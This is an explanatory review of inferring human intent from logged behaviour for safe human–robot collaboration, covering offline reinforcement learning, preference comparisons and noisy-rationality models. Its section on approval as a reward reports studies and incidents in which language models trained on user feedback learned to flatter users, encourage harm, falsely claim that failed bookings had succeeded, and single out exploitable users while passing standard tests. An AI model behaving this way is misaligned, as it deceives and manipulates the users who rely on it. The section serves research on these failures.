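# Inferring Human Intent from Prior Experience for Safe Human–AI Collaboration

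## The problem and the ideas it rests on

Inferring human intent from prior experience means working out what a person wants, and how to bring it about, from an existing record of behaviour. Suppose a household robot has spent eight months in one flat and has recorded every movement it made there: trips between the kitchen and the hallway, attempts to grip mugs that it sometimes dropped, and long stretches of aimless motion from the weeks when engineers were calibrating its arm. A new tenant moves in. She wants the mugs on the left-hand shelf and hates having the robot on her rug, but she has told it neither. The robot could try things and watch her react, but it might break some mugs and perhaps do something worse. Or it could go back to its recordings, ask her a few questions about them, and work out the rest without moving.

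Shin and Brown (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, gave the problem its present form. They wrote that a system that collaborates with people must identify the person's intent and then safely optimise its own behaviour to achieve it. They proposed to do both from a log of earlier experience, which could even be random. Their examples are a house-cleaning robot that must adapt to the layout, occupants and chores of each home, and an assistive robot in a hospital whose patients differ in preferences, physical abilities and rehabilitation goals. They thought trial and error would probably be unacceptable in such places. Simulation is the obvious substitute, but behaviour that works in a simulator still has to work on the real machine.

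A robot can do well at one task and fail at the other. It may have learned where the tenant wants her mugs but be unable to get a full tray round the corner, or it may carry trays well but take them to the wrong room. The log supplies clips to show the tenant when the robot is finding out what she wants, and evidence about what each action leads to when it is acting on her answer.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

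The terms for this problem come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can learn to act from the consequences of its actions. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot stands, what its gripper holds, and where the mugs are. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as turning its wheels or closing the gripper. The world then moves to a new state, which depends partly on chance, since a wet mug sometimes slips. A *trajectory* is a whole run of states and actions, such as from when the robot leaves its charging dock until it returns, and a *clip* is a short piece of one. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state. It can specify one action or give a probability to each.

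A *reward* is a number that scores a state, or an action in a state. What the robot should maximise is the *return*, the total of the rewards over time. Otherwise it would grab whatever scores well now and pay for it later. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the case of a drone that serves a dense cluster of users on a low battery: staying put earns the most at that moment and soon ends the mission. Most formulations also shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and near 1 the distant future counts almost as much as the present. The aim is then a policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

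$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^{2}\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward function, and at step $t$ the robot takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the robot gets a reward of 10 for putting a mug in the right place and that $\gamma$ is 0.9. The route across the rug takes three steps, so its return is $10 \times 0.9^3$, or about 7.3. The route round the rug takes six steps and returns about 5.3, so the robot should cross the rug. Now suppose the tenant dislikes the robot crossing the rug enough that stepping on it, which happens at step one, has a reward of −3. The return of the short route falls by $3 \times 0.9 = 2.7$ to about 4.6, so the robot should go round. The best policy changes because her wishes do, even though the flat, the mugs and the eight months of recordings stay the same.

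The standard model for all this is the Markov decision process, which collects the states, the actions, the reward function, the discount factor, the starting conditions and the chances of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that those chances depend on the current state and action alone and not on the history before them. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under such a process as

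$$p_\pi(\tau)=d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here $d_0$ gives the probability of each starting state, $H$ is the length of the run, and $T$ gives the probability of each next state. The robot chooses the policy $\pi$, while $T$ depends on physical features of the flat, such as how well the floors grip and how easily the mugs slip. A log of movements is evidence about $T$, whatever purpose the movements had. The reward function, which describes what the tenant wants, does not appear in the formula, and a log of aimless motion contains no information about it.

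### Learning with and without new trials

Ordinary reinforcement learning is *online*. The system acts, records what happened, improves its policy, and acts again with the new policy, many thousands of times. Some methods, called off-policy methods, store and reuse old experience, but they still collect more with each new policy.

*Offline* reinforcement learning trains a policy on a log that is collected once and then stays fixed. The policy that collected the log may be unknown, and the new policy does not interact with the world until training is over. Researchers worked on this from about 2005 under the name "batch" reinforcement learning, which Levine and colleagues avoid because "batch" also has an unrelated meaning in machine learning. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, say the motive is that interaction is expensive and dangerous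 in many domains, and that education, healthcare and robotics have the most to gain. In medicine, for instance, where nobody would let a half-trained policy learn by treating patients, the log would be the treatment histories of real patients, with the physicians' decisions as the actions.

Levine and colleagues also describe a home cooking robot that keeps the data from every skill it has learned. If it has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers, it could plausibly learn to make a soup with onions and carrots from those recordings alone. The hope is that the new tenant's robot can similarly learn her preferred way of clearing a table, since the log may contain every step of it even though nobody recorded the whole sequence.

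The drawback is that the system cannot test its guesses. A policy that improves on the log must do something that is not in the log, and the system has to predict the result from the data it has. How well this works depends on coverage, meaning how well the log includes the states and actions that the new policy would visit. Many methods also add pessimism, which means deliberately assigning a low value to actions whose results are poorly covered in the log.

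The problem that Shin and Brown posed is harder than the usual form of offline reinforcement learning, in which the log records the state, the action, the next state and the reward at each step. Their log has no rewards. Nobody could have scored the eight months of recordings for the new tenant, because she had not yet arrived. The system instead gets a small number of comparisons between stretches of the log, and from these it must recover a reward function that it can apply to every recorded step. An advantage of a log without rewards is that it isn't specific to one person, so the same eight months can be reused for the next tenant with different scores.

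### Why intent becomes a reward function

Representing what someone wants as a scoring rule works better than recording and copying what a good helper does when circumstances change. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. Blindly following an expert's path would not work because the traffic is different every time, but the driver still cares about keeping a safe following distance and a reasonable speed, and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. They write that the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The kitchen example supports this presupposition. If someone moves a chair, the movements that put away the mugs the day before fail, but the score for a mug on the left-hand shelf still applies.

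The system has to infer the reward function because people often find it hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng say that they drive competently but could not confidently state the weights that make up "driving well". They report that, in practice, engineers adjust the numbers by hand until the behaviour looks right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar point about a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a simple function often produces behaviour that scores highly but isn't what anyone wanted. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes the established approach to inferring intent, which is to find the goal or reward function that best explains what a person did. Another system can then use the result to predict,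 imitate or assist that person.

A reward function is much narrower than intent in everyday speech, and it leaves out some of what people mean by wanting something. But it has an exact meaning. In *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2023) found that researchers in their field use "intention" for anything from an overall strategy to the choice of an object to a preference. They call the notion "complicated and ill defined".

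A reward function most clearly leaves out the reasons for a preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls preference a "thin" concept because it records only that one thing is better than another. The robot may learn a 3-point penalty for crossing the rug without learning why the rug matters. Suppose it is an heirloom, and the tenant gives it to her sister and buys a cheap one. A human helper who knew the reason would see that the wish no longer applied, but the robot could not tell this from the number −3. A single scale also implies that everything on it can be traded off at some rate. With the numbers above, delivering enough mugs quickly would justify walking across the rug, which may be fine, but the same arithmetic would be unacceptable if applied to reading her letters. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* considers treating the reward function as something people compute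 from several distinct value judgments, but objects that this still assumes those values are always commensurable and still doesn't justify the trade-offs.

Permissions also fit badly into preference-based models of value. "Ask before you go into a bedroom" is a rule between people who share a home, and it holds even on days when nobody would mind the robot going in. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) says that these models cannot represent shared norms and that they equate addiction with authentic preference.

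Some wishes about how a task is done are easy to express as a reward on states, and others are harder. On the project page for their method, Shin, Brown and Dragan describe a maze with a region in the middle that the robot can cross but its supervisor does not want it to enter. A low reward for being in that region expresses the wish completely. "Don't run the vacuum while I'm on the phone" can also be expressed this way if the state includes whether the speaker is on the phone. A designer can always add that variable to the model, but doing so will not add her phone calls to a log made before she moved in, which contains only what its sensors happened to record.

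### Judge, demonstrator and partner

The person whose intent the system is trying to infer can be a judge, a demonstrator or a partner, and what the system can learn depends heavily on which role they have.

A *judge* evaluates recorded behaviour. For example, the tenant watches two short clips of the robot clearing a table and picks the better one. She doesn't need to be able to do the task herself or steer the robot through it. Christiano and colleagues want their method to work for tasks where people can only recognise the behaviour they want. Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, describe changing the expert's role "from a demonstrator to a judge", though their judge scores each trajectory instead of comparing two. The behaviour usually has to be produced before it can be judged. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks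 and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, observe that this normally means either running the robot, which can be unsafe, or simulating it accurately enough to trust the result. With a log, the robot has already made the movements and the system only has to replay them.

A *demonstrator* is someone whose actions are recorded in the log. Suppose the previous tenant often steered the robot by remote control. Her recorded choices are evidence of what she wanted, and the system can infer a reward function from them if it assumes something about how her choices relate to her wishes. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert is trying to maximise an unknown reward function, "without necessarily succeeding". Shin and Brown assume less about their data, which may come from random actions, a variety of hand-written policies, or several demonstrators who each wanted something different.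 The last case needs care because the previous tenant's choices are evidence of what she wanted, which may differ from what someone else wants. If the log is random, there is no demonstrator, so the system can learn about intent only from the judge.

A *partner* acts in the same place and at the same time as the robot. Hoffman and colleagues describe a person who sets out car parts for a robot to weld. The robot could wait for a command, but it would be much more helpful if it could work out which stage of the assembly they had reached and where the next part was likely to go. Inferring intent is harder because the partner also responds to the robot. In *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), a robot car tries to move into a lane that a human driver occupies, and what the driver does depends on what the car does first. The car infers the driver's intention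 during the interaction, choosing actions partly to learn from the driver's response.

In the formula for trajectories, the partner is now part of $T$. Whether the robot reaches the sink depends on whether the tenant steps aside, which depends on how the robot approaches. A log from a different tenant, or from the same tenant with a slower robot, may therefore reflect a different $T$. Hoffman and colleagues write more generally that people's adaptiveness makes any inference about them "expire quickly".

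A judge can be treated formally as a very restricted partner. Christiano and colleagues relate their method to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a two-player game in which a human and a robot both try to maximise the human's reward. In their version, the human can only state preferences. Research on the two roles has nonetheless been largely separate. Hoffman and colleagues leave preference learning and learning from demonstration out of their review, though they acknowledge that both clearly involve inferring intentions. In a real home, the same person can have both roles. The tenant who compares clips in the morning may cook next to the robot that evening, even though the clips she judged came from a kitchen without her in it.

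### Where the problem came from

The problem combines inverse reinforcement learning, learning from human preferences and offline reinforcement learning, all of which are older than the combination. Stuart Russell posed inverse reinforcement learning, the recovery of a reward function from behaviour, in 1998. Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in 2000, and Abbeel and Ng built apprenticeship learning on it in 2004. From 2011 several groups trained systems on people's ratings or rankings of behaviour, mostly in small settings. Christiano and colleagues applied this idea to deep neural networks in 2017, but their judges compared clips of the system's current behaviour, so it had to keep acting throughout training. Offline reinforcement learning grew out of the batch methods of 2005. Shin and Brown combined these ideas in 2021 in a paper for a workshop on human–AI collaboration,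 and called their method OPAL. They wrote that earlier offline apprenticeship methods either worked in simple environments with hand-made features or needed expert demonstrations or numerical scores from experts. The fuller version of 2023, with Anca Dragan as a third author, renamed the method Offline Preference-based Reward Learning, or OPRL. Shin and colleagues acknowledge there that the individual components are not new, but present offline preference-based reward learning as a new problem. Most later work calls the field offline preference-based reinforcement learning.

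## Why trial and error is unsafe around people

The case for learning from a log rests on an argument against *live exploration*, trying actions in the real setting to learn what they lead to or how people respond. According to this argument, a system that does not know the consequences of its actions, or what people want, must try actions that it cannot be sure are acceptable. Around people, some consequences are irreversible, and some fall on people who never agreed to them. People also react, so exploration changes them, and a system that earns reward from their approval may learn to manipulate that approval. A log can supply what the trials would have taught, so the system should learn from the log instead. All of these premises have exceptions, some of them large.

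### Actions nobody can vouch for

A system that always picks the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one, so online methods make it try some actions just to learn from the results. The robot in the flat may not know whether a full tray will tip when it turns by the kitchen door. Or it may know how the tray behaves but not that the tenant hates rattling china at seven in the morning. A trial would settle either question, but it could break some mugs or anger the tenant.

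Small risks add up, because online learning takes so many trials. If each trial has an independent chance $p$ of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident in $n$ trials is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each trial independently carries a one in 10,000 risk of harming someone, the chance of at least one harm over 10,000 trials is about 63%. Someone might reasonably accept one such trial but refuse the whole course of training.

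Engineers can forbid dangerous actions and let the robot explore the rest, but they must already know which actions are dangerous. This also does little to stop the robot from acting against people's wishes. An engineer would think of the stairs and the stove, but probably not of the rattling china. Researchers have also built learners that flag risky actions and ask for help, or that guard against the worst outcomes instead of maximising the average. Shin and colleagues object that these learners still need either an accurate model of the world or direct interaction with it.

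### Permanent harm and people who did not agree

A simulator can restore the starting state after a failed trial, but a home cannot be reset. A tenant can replace a broken mug, but she cannot undo a burn or take back a secret that a robot repeated to a visitor. Maximising the average return ignores whether a harm can be reversed, because it treats every harm as a negative number that later successes can outweigh. Those successes may benefit other people and not the patient whom the policy injured early in its training.

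Consent only partly addresses this problem. The tenant might accept a month of broken crockery to get a robot that suits her, but her guests have not agreed to let a robot learn by trial and error around them. Neither has the driver in the next lane when a robot car is learning to merge.

Still, many things a household robot might try are harmless. Fetching the wrong ingredient wastes a few seconds, which most people would tolerate. The risk of harm therefore rules out only some trials, and an argument against all live exploration needs further support.

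### When approval is the reward

A robot car can learn about the driver beside it by edging towards a gap, but this can also frighten the driver. In *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*, participants in a driving simulator reported feeling unsafe when the other car changed lanes very close to them. A driver who has been frightened in this way may treat the next robot car differently, so the trials may change the behaviour they were meant to measure.

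The problem gets worse when the person's approval is itself the reward. The system then does better if it serves the person well, and also if it gets the person to approve of something bad. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training finds the second route. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and let it talk to users whom other language models simulated. The simulated users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round the researchers trained the model towards the answers that users had liked, and then collected new conversations with the updated model. They chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

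- a user describes a harmful temptation to a therapy chatbot
- a user wants to book something through a tool that returns an error
- a user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time
- a user asks about politics

The settings had 28 variants and 128,000 opening prompts between them.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted that encouragement. In the booking setting, the user could not see the error, and the model learned to falsely report that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy users more realistic, so that most rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% would reward harmful answers, the model learned to recognise those users from their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy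 (agreeing with or flattering the user) showed no difference between this model and the original.

Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training set, did little to stop the harm in the therapy setting, though it made models look better on the standard tests. Using a second language model to filter out bad conversations often helped more, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and instead nudged users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

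All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers built the exploitable feedback into them. The experiment therefore shows that an AI trained this way will find and exploit such feedback where it exists, but it doesn't measure how often real people give it.

OpenAI ran into a milder version with real users in 2025. On 24 April it began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and by that Sunday it had realised something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began withdrawing the update on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened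 its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Approval also misled OpenAI at the next stage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead with the update because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Outsiders can't tell how much of the fault came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since the update combined several changes and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

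*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what real people approve of. It studied conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over their personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average when users had visibly adopted false beliefs. They were well below average when users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its judgments, and users often expressed regret in these cases. This pattern seems consistent with people marking down a harm only once they have noticed it. However,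 the ratings apply to whole conversations, and no one knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

Other findings suggest that models don't learn flattery simply because people reward it. Sharma and colleagues used a standard preference model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 test prompts. The share of harmful answers changed little. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large sets of human comparisons. For each set, they subtracted the share of pairs in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which people preferred the more agreeable one. The margins were only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and many of the positive margins came from cases where agreeing was right. The worrying exception was when a user made an invalid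 moral or interpersonal claim. The margin was then 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two answers, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which collected judgments from annotators in five countries to study diverse values.

It is also unclear how much sycophancy comes from feedback training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models were sycophantic without any feedback training, and a failed attempt to replicate that finding on OpenAI's models.

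So the premise holds, but in a weaker form than the simulated therapy sessions might suggest. Real people's approval contains some exploitable error, concentrated in particular people and topics. Williams and colleagues give good reason to think that training can find such errors.

This is a problem for the offline approach too, because the comparisons that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined are also logs. If a judge prefers a flattering clip, the reward function will reward flattery even if the system never interacts with her. However, the system cannot try a new tactic on her offline, see that it worked and refine it.

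### Who pays for the log

Some evidence suggests that a log can replace trials. Shin and colleagues gave their method recordings of a simulated robot travelling between random points in a maze. The method learned to circle the maze anticlockwise from a person's comparisons of short clips, although no recording contained a full circle. This works only if the log covers the actions the new policy needs.

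However, collecting the log can also endanger people. The robot's eight months of recordings include mugs it dropped in front of earlier occupants. The risk is greatest with a random log, because the robot has to move at random around people, which is what learning from a log is meant to avoid. Careful operators can collect a safer log, but it will contain few accidents and so give little evidence about what causes them. At best, a log limits the risk to one period of collection, whereas live exploration would put each new tenant through a new round of trials. Sometimes the log can be collected where nobody gets hurt, such as in a driving simulator.

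The other difficulty is that when a policy trained entirely on logged data is first deployed, every action is still a live trial of sorts. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) argues that robot policies trained offline are brittle, and that robots must keep adapting from feedback once they are in use. Its method relies on people stepping in when the robot goes wrong. In a pilot study, eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to take over after its progress had stalled for a while, and a single poor action did not reliably prompt them. That delay is fine when a robot cannot find a drawer handle, but stepping in is too late once it has let go of a kettle. People might well react faster with a real kettle, since nothing was at stake in the simulation.

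Deployment can also be a much larger trial than any before it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, which had generally looked good in offline tests. OpenAI later planned an opt-in testing phase for some releases, so the first users of those models would at least have agreed to test them.

### Gentle probing

If some live trials are harmless and some are necessary anyway, the system might do better to choose its trials well than to avoid them. The lane-changing car in *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* does this. It starts out unsure whether the driver beside it is aggressive or conservative. Waiting teaches it nothing, because both kinds of driver hold their speed. If it begins to move over, a conservative driver slows down and an aggressive one may accelerate. The car scores each action $a$ in a traffic situation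 $x$ by

$$\beta\,p^{G}(x,a)\,r^{B}(b,x,a)+r^{R}(b,x,a)$$

plus the value of what it expects to follow. Here $r^{R}$ is the ordinary reward for making progress, and $b$ is the car's current belief about the driver. The bonus $r^{B}$ is the amount by which the action should shift that belief, $\beta$ sets how much information is worth, and $p^{G}$ estimates how safe it is to probe in this way.

Suppose the car assigns equal probability to the two kinds of driver, and edging over would raise the probability of one of them to 90%. Each of the two probabilities would change by 0.4, so the bonus is 0.8. The safety estimate, $p^{G}$, comes from recordings of a careful expert. If the expert took that action in that situation $n$ times, $p^{G}$ is $(0.05+n)/(5.05+n)$, which is about 0.01 for an action the expert never took and 0.8 for one taken 20 times. Multiplying the bonus by $p^{G}$ reduces it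 to 0.64 if the expert edged over 20 times, and to about 0.008 if the expert never did.

The researchers recorded ten people, each driving eight times aggressively and eight times conservatively, and used the recordings to build simulated drivers. They ran each test scenario 200 times. With plenty of room between the cars, probing got the robot car to its goal sooner than waiting did, and fewer than 2% of runs had a near-miss, meaning that the cars were less than a second from colliding at their current speeds. When the cars started close together at high speed, probing without the safety estimate caused many near-misses. At the intersection, the near-miss rate exceeded the 35% that the researchers took as typical of daily traffic. With the estimate, the car mostly waited, and near-misses fell sharply. These tests included no live drivers, and the car assumed that every driver was one of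 two types.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that probes for a person's goal while helping them. The robot and the person take turns to cook one of 30 recipes, and only the person knows which. The robot looks for moments when people with different goals would do different things next. For example, if salad and stew are both possible, it finishes gathering the shared ingredients and leaves the person to put the kale in the bowl or the pan. In simulation, a recipe took 18.7 steps on average, and this robot added 0.70. A method that chose actions for the largest immediate gain in information added 7.02. Another, which helped with whichever recipe seemed likeliest and did not steer the person towards revealing choices, added 11.0. On a real robot, with one of the researchers as the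 cook, the new method wasted one step on a smoothie and three on a parfait, while the other methods wasted seven to ten.

These trials take little effort and their results are reversible, so the argument against exploration doesn't seem to apply to them. But the simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, and the robot had a complete list of recipes to choose from. The same planning method also works on people who would rather hide their goals. In a game of hide-and-seek, the robot showed itself so that the other player would flee towards a revealing spot, then moved out of view to see where they went.

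### The case for asking while acting

Research on *assistance games* argues in general for having a robot learn while it works. The best-known version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a two-player game in which the person and the robot both work for the person's reward, which only the person knows. The robot has no separate learning phase. It treats asking a question as one more action, worth taking if the answer is likely to change what it does next.

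Suppose the robot is 70% sure that a new mug belongs on the left-hand shelf. Putting it in the right place earns 10 points, putting it in the wrong place loses 10, and interrupting the tenant to ask loses 1. Acting at once has an expected value of $0.7\times10-0.3\times10=4$, while asking first is worth $10-1=9$, so the robot should ask. Above 95% confidence, it should act without asking. A robot that has to ask all its questions beforehand can't make this calculation as well, because it doesn't yet know which situations will come up, and it may ask about guest towels in a flat that never has guests.

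Assistance games also address manipulation. They treat approval only as evidence of what a person wants, so a robot gains nothing by lying to get a thumbs-up. This is an advantage over rewarding the thumbs-up directly, but it depends on a correct model of how people give approval. If the robot assumes that people approve only of what is good for them, it will take their approval of flattery as proof that they want flattery. The robot can also change what a person wants.

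A robot can combine a log with live questions. The lane-changing car could probe safely because it had recordings of how drivers respond and of what an expert considered safe. An assistance robot needs similar knowledge before its first question, and a log is a good source. The robot could learn from its recordings which movements spill tea, and settle the choice of shelf later, when it is holding a mug and the tenant is in the room.

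### Which risk goes and which stays

Offline learning prevents the harm that half-trained policies do when a system learns by trying them on people. Between the last recording and the release of the finished policy, nothing the system tries can affect anyone, so it cannot practise on the people whose approval it is trying to win.

Training on a closed log does not undo the harm that people suffered while the log was being made. It also does not prevent the finished policy from making mistakes, and nobody has yet observed how people react to that policy. If the judges wrongly approved of some behavior, their comparisons carry the error into the reward function. The protection lasts only as long as the log stays closed. If the operator releases the policy, collects feedback on it and trains again, each release becomes a trial, and the process turns into the loop that Williams and colleagues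 studied.

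## What a record of behaviour reveals about what a person wants

A fixed record of behaviour can replace live trials only if it contains the information those trials would have provided. It always contains some evidence about how the world works, but it contains evidence about what a person wants only if that person's wishes influenced the recorded actions.

### Random, suboptimal and expert logs

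A *random log* records actions that nobody chose for a purpose, such as the arbitrary commands that engineers sent to the household robot while calibrating it. It can be very good evidence about physics because it includes bumps, slips and drops that a sensible operator would avoid. But it contains little data about situations far from the starting point. If placing a mug on the top shelf takes ten correct choices in a row from four possible moves, a random run will succeed about once in a million attempts. The log also contains no evidence of intent, though explaining why takes some mathematics.

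An *expert log* records the behaviour of someone who is good at getting what she wants. If a skilled tenant steers the robot by remote control, nearly every move she makes is evidence of her wishes. But because she is skilled, the log covers a narrow range of what can happen in the world, with few accidents to learn from. It is also incomplete evidence of what she wants. We can infer that she prefers mugs on the left-hand shelf to anywhere else, but not whether she would choose the table or the sink if that shelf were full.

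Most real recordings are *suboptimal logs*, in which somebody pursued a goal imperfectly or pursued a different goal. A suboptimal log covers more situations than an expert log because it includes mistakes and recoveries, but its evidence about intent is mixed with slips, bad habits and false beliefs. Whether a log is suboptimal also depends on whose intent the system is trying to infer. A previous tenant's expert log is suboptimal for a new tenant who wants the mugs on a different shelf.

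### From actions to goals

The simplest version of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person always takes the best action, and this causes two problems. A single mistake rules out the true reward function, because a perfect agent would never have made it. A reward of zero everywhere also fits any record of behaviour, since every action is then equally good.

The *noisily rational* model, also called Boltzmann rationality, deals with both problems. It assumes that people usually choose better actions over worse ones, and that large mistakes are rarer than small ones. The probability that a person with goal $g$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ is

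$$P(a\mid s,g)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\,Q_g(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of the action under that goal, meaning the return the person can expect after taking it. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks high-value actions. At $\beta=0$ all actions are equally likely, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always picks the best one. With a positive $\beta$, slips are less likely than good actions but still possible. A reward of zero would make behaviour aimless, so a record of purposeful behaviour is evidence against it.

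Bayes' rule then multiplies the earlier belief in each goal by the probability of the action under that goal, and normalises the results. Suppose someone is steering the robot to put a mug on either the left-hand shelf (goal A) or the right-hand shelf (goal B), and the two goals are equally likely. Under goal A, moving left is worth 2 and moving right is worth 0. Under goal B, the values are swapped. At $\beta=1$, the probability of moving left is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.88, under goal A and 0.12 under goal B. One step to the left raises the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.88.

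| $\beta$ | Chance of left under A | Chance of left under B | Belief in A after one step left | After two steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Two steps from a person with $\beta=0.5$ give as much evidence about the goal as one step from a person with $\beta=1$, so more data can make up for less reliable behaviour, but no amount of data can make up for $\beta=0$. Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues derive the same result in *High-Level Human Intention Learning for Cooperative Decision-Making* for a slightly different model, in which the person takes the best action with probability $q$ and otherwise picks at random from all the actions. At $q=0$, every recorded movement is equally probable under every goal, so the likelihood cancels out of Bayes' rule and the belief about the goal never changes.

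In simulations of the cases in between, a person and a helper shared five jobs in a maze of 32 cells. When $q$ was high, the helper did about as well as one that knew the person's goal. At $q=0.4$, its results were close to those of a helper that ignored the person, although the person still took the best of four moves 55% of the time.

Random behaviour alone gives no evidence of intent, so a person has to supply that evidence, for example by judging clips of the behaviour. A log of random behaviour can still help a system interpret purposeful behaviour by providing a baseline. If a robot crosses the rug on 30% of trips when driven at random but on 2% when the tenant steers it, she is probably avoiding the rug.

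### Choosing the wrong level of noise

A system needs a value for $\beta$, and a bad guess can make it confident of a goal the person doesn't have. Suppose it applies $\beta=1$ to ten random steps in the example above, taken by someone with neither goal. About three times in four, the steps won't split evenly, and the system will end up at least 98% sure of one of the goals.

The problem is milder when the system learns the values themselves instead of choosing from a list of goals with fixed values. Only the product of $\beta$ and the value enters the formula, so halving one and doubling the other predicts the same behaviour. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to show that a wrong assumption about the demonstrator's randomness only rescales the inferred reward. Given enough random steps, such a system should correctly infer a reward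 close to zero everywhere.

Another option is to infer $\beta$ along with the goal. Dragan recommends this in *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, and treats a low $\beta$ more as a sign that the model is wrong than as a sign that the person is irrational. If a tenant keeps steering the robot to the windowsill to water her plants, but the system's list of goals contains only two shelves, her driving will look almost random. The most likely explanation is that the list is incomplete.

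Goal inference can be useful even when it is often wrong. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) had 196 people play an online game in which each person split a set of small jobs with a virtual robot. One robot used the noisily rational model to predict where the person was heading. It was wrong about 27% of the time, yet teams finished 0.47 seconds sooner on average than with a robot that waited for the person to arrive. Teams whose robot received the person's choice directly finished 0.69 seconds sooner than with the waiting robot. But participants only clicked on a destination and the software drew the path, so the study didn't test whether people's own movements fit the model. The robot could also revise its guess at every step, which a system that trains on a log cannot do.

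### Doing better than the demonstrator

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations are close to optimal. A system that maximises this reward usually performs about as well as its demonstrator, which is a problem if the demonstrator was bad. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that looks for a reward function that explains a ranking of the demonstrations instead. T-REX takes a set of poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best, cuts them into clips, and trains a neural network to score each moment so that clips from better demonstrations get higher totals. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that maximises the learned score.

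Suppose a tenant steers the robot on three clumsy evenings. She puts away two, four and then six mugs, and breaks three, two and then one. She ranks the last evening best. A reward function that adds points for mugs on the shelf and subtracts them for breakages fits her ranking. It gives a higher score still to an evening with ten mugs and no breakages, which she has never managed. But a reward function based on anything else that varied with the ranking would fit too. If the better evenings were also longer, the robot might learn to take longer than necessary.

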